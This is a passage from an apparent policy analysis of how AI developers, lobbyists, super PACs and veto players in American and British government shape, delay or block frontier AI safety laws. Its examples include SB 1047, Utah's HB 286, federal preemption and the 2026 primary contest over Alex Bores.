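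He also suggests separating parts of the industry, so that the companies with the most money are not also the ones with the most jobs and public sympathy. Competing companies might then lobby against one another and reveal what they know about the technology's risks. This part of the argument is less secure, because Callander reports from his earlier work with H. Li that regulators find it harder to get information about harms out of companies when the market is more competitive. Rivals who lobby on opposite sides may expose each other's weaknesses, but he doesn't explain why that would outweigh the effect he found earlier.

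The chapter is a short sketch, and Callander doesn't test it on data. Its most direct example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US election cycle while the government was still working out how to regulate it. Still, the race explains why a cheap disclosure rule may matter a lot to both sides. Compute reporting and incident disclosure let regulators learn before the industry grows further. The reports would show whether strict rules are needed, so a developer that wants to avoid such rules later has reason to resist reporting.

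### Two tests on American lobbying

The largest test of whether money and organisation decide political outcomes found that the richer side does not usually win. That test, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), followed 98 issues in national politics. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), a paper from the same project, reports that the project selected issues at random, conducted more than 300 interviews and collected data on over 1,200 organised interests. Business and other occupational groups had a clear advantage in resources.

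That advantage produced little visible change. About 60% of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and according to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. UNC Endeavors, a magazine of the University of North Carolina, reports that the side with more lobbyists, larger donations and bigger budgets won only half the time. Clever arguments did not explain the results either, since advocates managed to reframe only four of the issues, according to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010).

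The findings are weaker evidence against Olson than they may seem. He was explaining who organises, while Baumgartner and his colleagues compared interests that had already organised, so they would not have counted a public that never formed a lobby as a loser. Existing policy may also already favour the rich and well organised, who then need only defend it. Baumgartner himself said that money matters and that the political system is biased towards the wealthy.

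*Lobbying and Policy Change* does show that defending the status quo is a large advantage. The book's summary describes "a tremendous bias in favor of the status quo", though policy tended to change significantly when advocates finally succeeded. No federal law regulates the development of frontier models, so in Washington this bias protects the developers. In California, New York and Illinois, the laws are now the status quo, so the bias works against companies that want them repealed.

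The second study measured how lobbying affected a single bill. The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. It passed the House but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

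The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode wanted to identify which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill without relying on the companies' own statements. They used a prediction market, where people traded on whether the bill would pass. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, an account from Meng's research group, emLab, explains that they checked how each company's share price moved when trading implied a higher chance of passage. They classed companies whose shares rose as expected winners and those whose shares fell as expected losers, then compared these estimates with lobbying records.

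Companies with more at stake in the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying, as Olson's condition would suggest. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) reports a statistically significant link between a company's spending and the expected change in its share value. Companies expected to gain from the bill outspent those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* estimates that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. The researchers valued that drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage.

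The 13 points come from a game-theoretic model, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying. The share-price method covers only companies with publicly traded shares, and several frontier developers had none when the first state laws passed. Unlike an AI disclosure rule, the bill created large corporate winners as well as losers, so it is better evidence of how companies fight each other than of how they fight an unorganised public.

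The five-company example seems to make influence too cheap. Dividing $700 million by 13 points gives about $54 million a point, compared with $1 million in the example. At that price a 10-point shift would cost $540 million, and no company with $200 million at stake would pay for it. This estimate is too high, because much of each side's spending cancelled out the other's. A state AI bill with few organised supporters should be much cheaper to weaken. But the example's conclusion depends on the price of influence at least as much as on the number of companies, and nobody has measured that price for an AI bill.

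### When the public wins anyway

The main objection to this theory is that diffuse groups often win, which would not happen if Olson's condition alone determined who wins. Congress passed car safety standards over the manufacturers' resistance. Retirees, patients and consumers have all gained lasting influence over policy, and legislators may trust them more than companies that argue for their own interests.

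Much of the public's influence on policy comes from issues becoming salient, meaning many people notice them and care enough to let them affect their vote. Voting on an issue takes a citizen almost no extra effort, so the calculation that rules out funding a $10 million campaign does not apply. News coverage also saves people from having to research a policy themselves. Stigler allowed for this when he wrote that the political system carries out the strongly felt preferences of majorities and disregards their weaker ones. Olson likewise found that an industry was most powerful when it was the only organised force on a question, and less so when the question divided the whole country. The 2026 US elections are an early case of AI becoming such a question.

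An advocate can have a similar effect even when most voters pay no attention. A donor who cares about the benefit to everybody, and not only about her own $2, values a 10-point shift in the example at the full $200 million, so she has reason to pay the $10 million alone. One such donor turns a latent group into a privileged one. It takes only one rich donor, or a few determined staff at a group like Encode, to put the other side of the case to a legislature, though Olson assumed that this kind of altruism was rare enough to ignore.

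Defenders of the theory reply that public attention fades while the companies' stake remains. A scandal may carry a bill through a vote, but somebody must then watch the final negotiations, the agency's detailed rules and the budget for enforcing them. The RAISE Act's fines, for example, were cut after the New York legislature had first passed the bill. Few voters will have followed the talks over the final text, but a company with a lawyer in Albany could follow them every week. The reply is more convincing about details like these than about whether a law passes at all.

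The theory can't be tested if every counterexample is explained after the fact by public attention or the work of some advocate. Olson saw a similar risk in his own work and refused to define a small group as any group that manages to act, because his theory could then never be wrong. For AI laws, his theory predicts that a costly rule the developers oppose will rarely pass in a year when few voters care about AI and no well-funded group is pushing for it. Several laws passed under those conditions would count heavily against it.

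## Where a rule can be stopped or delayed

How much a company must spend to stop a bill depends partly on how many people it has to persuade. A new law passes only if every veto player agrees, so its opponents need just one to refuse. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a theory of policy change from this asymmetry, which helps show where developers, or officials who object for their own reasons, can stop an AI rule.

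### Tsebelis's theory of veto players

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term "winset" for the set of alternatives that every veto player would prefer to the status quo, the policy already in force. If the winset is empty, the policy cannot change. If it is small, few changes can pass, and they are usually modest. Adding veto players tends to shrink the winset, and so does moving their preferences further apart.

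Suppose AI bills range in strictness from 0 (no law) to 10. Each veto player has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A governor whose favourite is 2 will accept any bill below 4, because such a bill is closer to 2 than no law is.

| Veto player | Favourite strictness | Accepts any bill below |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 5 | 10 |
| Senate | 4 | 8 |
| Governor | 2 | 4 |

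Only bills below 4 can pass. Persuading the Assembly to move from 5 to 3 would not change that limit, because the Assembly would still accept anything below 6. Moving the governor from 2 to 1 would halve the limit to 2. If the governor came to prefer no law, nothing would pass, even if both chambers wanted a bill. Opponents therefore do best to focus on the veto player already closest to the status quo.

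An extra veto player does not always make change harder. A second chamber with a favourite of 3 would accept anything below 6, so the limit would stay at 4. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", because its preferences lie between those of players who already have a veto. A French president from the same party as the parliamentary majority is absorbed. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in the 1980s, he refused to sign its ordinances (decrees with the force of law), so the majority had to pass the measures through parliament as ordinary bills.

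For the same reason, a law is hard to change once it has passed. If a bill of strictness 3 becomes law, the governor would still like a weaker one, but both chambers prefer 3 to anything lower and will refuse. Tsebelis takes no side on whether this stability is good, which depends on whether one likes the status quo.

Tsebelis uses Europe as an example of change becoming easier. Before the Single European Act of 1987, governments in the Council of Ministers normally decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The act introduced voting by qualified majority (more than half, but less than everyone), and within five years the member states had passed hundreds of laws to complete the single market. The governments also wanted that market, so the voting rule was not the only cause. According to a review from the Independent Institute, a think tank, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock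 had made the basic point about numbers in 1962, and many of Tsebelis's claims hold only under certain conditions.

### From draft to enforcement

Tsebelis mostly counts legislative chambers, presidents and parties. He deliberately leaves out individuals whose influence varies between countries, such as a powerful minister. A bill's opponents need to consider these individuals too, because many people handle a rule between its first draft and its enforcement.

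| Stage | Who can stop or delay the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The sponsor, who may drop a duty to win votes | The audits in early drafts of California's SB 53 |
| Committee | The committee's members, by voting it down or not voting | Utah's HB 286 survived this stage |
| Floor | Leaders who decide when the chamber votes | Utah's HB 286 never got a vote |
| Signature | The governor or president | California's SB 1047 |
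| Agency rulemaking | The agency that writes the details, or the president above it | Federal compute reporting |
| Start date | The legislature, by postponing it | Colorado's AI Act |
| Override from above | Congress or a federal court | The proposed moratorium on state AI laws |

A rule with an independent 80% chance of surviving each of seven stages would survive all of them only 21% of the time. In practice the stages are linked, since a bill that the majority party's leaders want will probably do well at several of them. Still, a single loss usually forces supporters to start over the next year, while opponents who lose in committee can try again on the floor and then with the governor.

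### California's SB 1047: a governor's veto

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to turn off the models they controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state's attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

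OpenAI, Meta and Google openly opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. The Chamber of Commerce was among the organisations that urged a veto, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. But Anthropic asked for amendments, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Some politicians in Newsom's own party opposed it, including Nancy Pelosi and eight California Democrats in Congress who asked him to veto it if it passed.

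Newsom's main stated objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, but he wanted any law to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

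Critics found these reasons weak. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Senator Wiener complained in a statement published by his office that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same compute threshold, which also casts doubt on the objection to the trigger. He may have changed his mind about the evidence, because a group of experts he convened had reported on frontier AI by then. But the bills differed most in what they required, and SB 53 doesn't include the shutdown requirement or audits. In Tsebelis's model, a governor close to the status quo rejected a strict bill and accepted a milder one.

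The developers' letters are on record, but nothing in the record shows how they affected Newsom. His message opens with the claim that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor who relies on those companies for jobs and tax revenue has a reason to avoid upsetting them even without any lobbying.

Asking a governor for a veto can also fail. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, the computer industry association, asked for a veto of SB 5, a broad Connecticut AI bill, in May 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill.

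### Federal compute reporting: a president's revocation

President Biden created the federal duty to report large training runs through Executive Order 14110, without a vote in Congress. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. An executive order doesn't have to pass the House and the Senate, where a bill might have failed, but the next president can also undo it without their approval.

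The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its detailed rule only about four months before the change of president, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Days later he ordered agencies to put AI innovation and lighter regulation first, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Because the bureau hadn't finished the rule, the new administration could leave it as a proposal. Repealing a finished rule would normally have required a new rulemaking with public comments.

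Industry groups tried to weaken the rule, but their comments do not explain the revocation. CCIA's requests would have left a reporting duty in place. In its platform of July 2024, two months before the bureau published the proposed rule, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order. The party said the order hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. Some technology investors held similar views and may have influenced the party, but Trump also had an ordinary political reason to cancel his predecessor's order.

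### Utah's HB 286: pressure from Washington

HB 286 resembled California's SB 53, including the 15-day limit for incident reports, but added protections for children. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a large frontier developer would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The highest fines would have matched New York's.

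The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican in a Republican-controlled legislature. A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026, with two members absent. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list two speakers against the bill, TechNet (a technology trade association) and the Abundance Institute (a group that promotes new technology). They list no AI developer among the speakers. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* reports that the technology industry complained of vague wording.

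On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The office gave no legal argument and suggested no amendments. Someone who had talked with the White House told Axios that an official had said nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him (*Scoop*, 2026).

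The order of events makes it hard to judge how much the memo mattered. The bill history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill (held it on the floor without a vote) on 5 February, a week before the memo. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) instead reports that the House majority leader moved to circle it only days after the memo. White House officials may already have been opposing the bill by 5 February, since Axios reported on 15 February that they had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it.

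The memo therefore can't have caused the first delay, though it may have kept the bill from coming back. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so leaders can kill a bill by taking no action on it. The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee on 3 March, according to a tracker run by the advocacy group Better Utah, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists the bill as not passed as of 6 March. Better Utah's tracker shows that the bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reports that it died there.

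Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports a campaigner's claim that the memo caused enough confusion to doom the bill. She had an interest in blaming Washington, but House Speaker Mike Schultz also said that he understood the administration's concerns. The White House had no legal power to veto a Utah bill, so it relied on Utah's Republican leaders being reluctant to oppose a Republican president.

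The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns without explaining them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had repeatedly argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden the industry. A conservative critic, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, told NPR that Sacks could hardly cite national security after pushing to loosen export controls on chips for China. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so his views overlapped with the industry's, but that does not show that any developer asked him to stop this bill.

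The White House had more success in state legislatures than its legal powers would suggest. In Florida, the Senate passed an AI bill that Governor Ron DeSantis supported, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. But fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March objecting to this kind of pressure. Fiefia defied the White House and still unseated a sitting state senator in a June primary, with 69.5% of the vote. By September, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, wanted Congress to set national rules and called for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*).

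### Overriding the states

Federal preemption could stop state AI bills all at once, so opponents wouldn't have to work against them in each state capital. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The vote shows that veto players can protect rules as well as block them. The moratorium needed the Senate's agreement, and many Republican senators didn't want to cancel laws their own states had passed. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove it, was worried about losing state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

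Developers took different positions on preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set up three kinds of pressure:

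- The Justice Department would form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States with such laws would lose access to some leftover money from BEAD, a federal programme that pays for broadband networks.

Trump explained the order as a response to competition with China. At the signing, he said that there would be only one winner and that companies had no chance if they needed approval from 50 states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The order listed child safety among the exceptions to the preemption it sought, but this exception did not help Utah's bill.

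An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute, the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the attorney general's memo of 9 January 2026 said the task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is illegal for some other reason.

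On 9 April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by systems used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios could not establish whether the task force was responsible for the intervention (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

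xAI and the government both wanted to end the law, but officials had an additional reason. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law would force AI models to promote "ideological bias" while making an exception for discrimination intended to increase diversity. That complaint has little bearing on incident disclosure or compute reporting, which don't tell a model what to say.

The court never had to rule because Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement on 14 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The suits may have hurried the legislature, but it had already postponed the original law's start date from February to June 2026 and had been trying to amend the law before xAI sued. The postponement itself helped companies that disliked the law, because it kept the old duties from taking effect before the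 legislature replaced them.

Other parts of the federal effort moved slowly. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March 2026, but the department had not published it when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) discussed the case that spring. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had already repealed that law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (the EPIC in Broadband Breakfast's title) also told the Federal Trade Commission that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

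In November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force absorbs the January group and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits. The task force also handles criminal enforcement and foreign states' misuse of AI, so challenges to state laws are now only part of its work.

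The order has so far done little to stop frontier AI laws that states have already passed. In March, Axios expected California's and New York's laws to be among the first targets, but Broadband Breakfast's late-November accounts of the federal effort mention no suit against either. New York and Illinois have both completed frontier AI laws since Trump signed the order. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating AI more, but with narrower bills. The order may be part of the reason the bills were narrower, but Levy points out that governors had already vetoed or derailed several broader ones as too onerous for the industry.

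### The UK's missing bill

Counting veto players does not easily explain Britain's delay. Tsebelis counts one in a Westminster system, the governing party. Labour promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models, and in July 2024 it won a majority large enough that no other party could have stopped a bill. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a new government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Yet the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for AI legislation.

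The theory explains when a government can change the law, but not whether it will want to. When there is a single veto player, opponents also have only one player to focus on. Ministers can stop a bill without rejecting it by leaving it out of the year's legislative programme, so they don't risk losing a vote or have to defend a veto message.

The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had postponed the bill because they wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June 2025 they were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. That bill would have taken longer to write and drawn in publishers, musicians and film companies, who were already fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI.

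It is hard to tell how far developers caused the delay, because ministers had not published a bill for companies to oppose in public. There are therefore no letters like those on SB 1047. The fear of losing investment can also influence a minister even if no company lobbies. Ministers had their own reasons for delay too, because they wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington.

### The White House accord: a promise in place of a law

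A voluntary agreement can also take the place of a rule. Gehrke reports that in mid-September 2026 Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX" and saying the only safeguard needed was a president with a high IQ. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies, which NDTV Profit named as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

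The accord's call for an external auditor goes further than California's law, which requires none. But California can fine a large developer that breaks its law, whereas nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The main penalty for a signatory that failed to appoint an auditor would be embarrassment, and companies that never signed would have no obligations under the accord.

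The companies signed the accord, but that doesn't mean they all preferred it to legislation. Reuters had reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation. Trump had reasons to favour a voluntary deal, since he opposed binding guardrails and could announce such a deal without votes in Congress.

An accord delays legislation if it convinces legislators that the problem is under control. The accord had not clearly done so by late November. The state laws remained in force, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill to regulate frontier developers, was still revising the bill.

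## Lobbying, election money and what they achieved

Companies usually start trying to influence a bill long before it reaches a governor. They do most of this in private, so researchers learn about it mainly by asking people who deal with policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in January and February 2024 about how the industry tries to influence American AI policy.

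### How AI companies influence policy

The researchers conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with experts on European policy. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

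| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies warn officials that regulation would help China win an "arms race" |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings, dinners and information sessions |
| Academic influence | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and supply computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and training data |
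| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and enjoy the company of famous executives |

Seven interviews also named influence on the media, and four named donations and gifts.

Agenda-setting often happens before anyone drafts a bill. For example, a company that publishes a voluntary safety policy gives legislators a starting point for a law. California's SB 53 largely codified such policies. That fits the experts' account, although a legislator who wanted a workable rule might have started from the same policies without prompting.

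According to one congressional staffer, trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. An official who hears the same objection from several of them may think the whole industry shares it. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

A company can fund researchers who already agree with it, so their views reach officials more often without the company having to change anyone's mind. Researchers who study large models also depend on companies for computing power, which gives them a reason to choose projects that companies find useful.

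The finding on information management suggests another reason for developers to resist disclosure rules. If officials know little about how a model works or how often it fails, they have to rely on the developer's account. Compute reporting and incident disclosure would both reduce that reliance, so developers may have reason to oppose them even if complying costs little.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest because of industry influence. Most of their interviewees did not think this had happened to American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mostly feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

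These counts measure how often experts named a channel, so they can't show how much any channel changed a law. Experts who have just seen a table of mechanisms may also name more of them than they would have on their own.

### Federal lobbying in 2026

Lobbying is easier to measure because companies must report what they spend on it in Washington. Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million for the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Both were company records. For the first half of the year, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million.

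Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly what each had spent in earlier years.

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own filings add up to only $5.8 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, but the smaller figure is safer to use because The Verge also counted nearly $6 million.

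These totals are a poor measure of the fight over frontier AI rules, because they cover every federal subject a company lobbied on and leave out lobbying in the states, where the laws have passed. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models and antitrust protection, while Anthropic's included children's online safety, export controls and electricity costs. Companies also lobby hardest when legislation looks likely, so a record quarter may mean they are losing.

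### How a super PAC can deter legislators

A super PAC is a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it has to disclose its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of such spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. The centre, which wants that legal framework overturned, also describes "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without disclosing their donors.

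Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements paid for by the AI and cryptocurrency industries in the Illinois primaries of March 2026 only occasionally alluded to either industry. They mostly carried promises to oppose President Trump and support liberal policies. A legislator who sponsors an AI bill may therefore face an expensive campaign about other issues, and can lose even if voters like the bill.

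A super PAC that has the money to attack only a few legislators can influence many more. Suppose sponsoring an AI bill raises a legislator's chance of re-election by 2 percentage points, and a $10 million campaign against her lowers it by 20. She will drop the bill if she thinks the chance of an attack is above one in ten. A super PAC with $100 million can pay for ten such campaigns. If 50 legislators plan to sponsor bills, each faces a one-in-five chance of attack. The expected loss is 4 points, which outweighs the 2-point gain, so all 50 have reason to drop their bills before the super PAC has spent anything on attacks.

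The same fund would deter nobody if 200 legislators sponsored the bill together, because each would then lose only 1 point on average. But they would have to trust one another to do so, since the first few sponsors run the greatest risk. The threat also weakens when voters care about AI. If sponsoring a bill were worth 5 points, the original 50 would go ahead. A rival super PAC could also help by cancelling half the damage from each attack, which would cut the expected loss to 2 points, no more than the bill was originally worth.

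There is a little evidence that officials respond to such threats. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials read the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show whether anyone dropped a bill.

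### Leading the Future and Public First

Andreessen Horowitz later helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million promised or donated. It supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI said the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity.

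The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and punish opponents. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network has one affiliate for Democratic candidates, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors.

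Public First, a rival network, started a few months later to support stricter safeguards and oppose federal preemption. Anthropic initially pledged $20 million to it, and its support had reached at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters. That money went to a nonprofit associated with the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Anthropic's $40 million should therefore not be counted as part of the network's campaign spending, although a restricted gift may free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

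The published totals for AI money differ mainly because they count different things:

- $250 million is what cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent on federal races, according to White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Cryptocurrency groups account for $170.5 million of it.
- Over $180 million is Campaign Legal Center's total for what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark-money groups. It measures donations, some of which the groups had not spent.
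- $79 million is spending by AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, takes it from White's tracker.
- $50.7 million is Sledge's total for the two main networks in the primaries only.
- $44.4 million and $27.9 million are the sums spent by groups that favour stricter rules and by groups allied with the industry. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) relays both from Politico.

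None of these totals includes the committees' post-election reports. Super PACs have to report large advertising purchases within a day or two, so the spending figures should change less than the fundraising ones. The totals also leave out money that wealthy donors spent through other groups. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. But he had many interests there besides AI rules.

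The side favoring regulation, whose benefits are diffuse, outspent the industry by 60%, which Olson's theory does not predict. This is probably because its donors included a frontier developer and AI engineers who had become rich from the technology. POGO quotes an AI safety advocate who said that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, but these totals show otherwise.

### The contest over Alex Bores

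The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly and a sponsor of the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Governor Hochul had already signed the act in March, so defeating Bores in June could not stop it, but his defeat could still serve as a warning to legislators elsewhere.

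Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him. Stan reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Fortune (2026) reports that all pro-safety super PACs together spent $19 million. The two sides therefore spent about $27 million on one primary. Sledge's lower figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks.

On 23 June Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Neither network had spent heavily to elect Lasher. Speaking to supporters, he told the two networks that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

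Leading the Future paid to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, did not share its views either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. He supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not. In a post quoted on Encode's website, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal for a spending trigger, thought it reasonable to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

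Nobody can say how many votes the $8 million changed. Bores had more than twice as much super PAC money supporting him as opposing him, but he lost. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had made Bores better known and brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Encode supports laws like the RAISE Act, so Calvin had an interest in making this argument, but Bores agreed that the spending had drawn attention to AI. Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores.

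The race could either deter or encourage a legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill. Sponsoring the RAISE Act drew $8 million in spending against Bores, who lost, but it also drew $19 million in support for him. Public First acted as the rival super PAC in the deterrence example, which offsets some of the damage. Its help is less reassuring to a state legislator in an ordinary race, because no network could spend $19 million on every sponsor.

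### The autumn and the November vote

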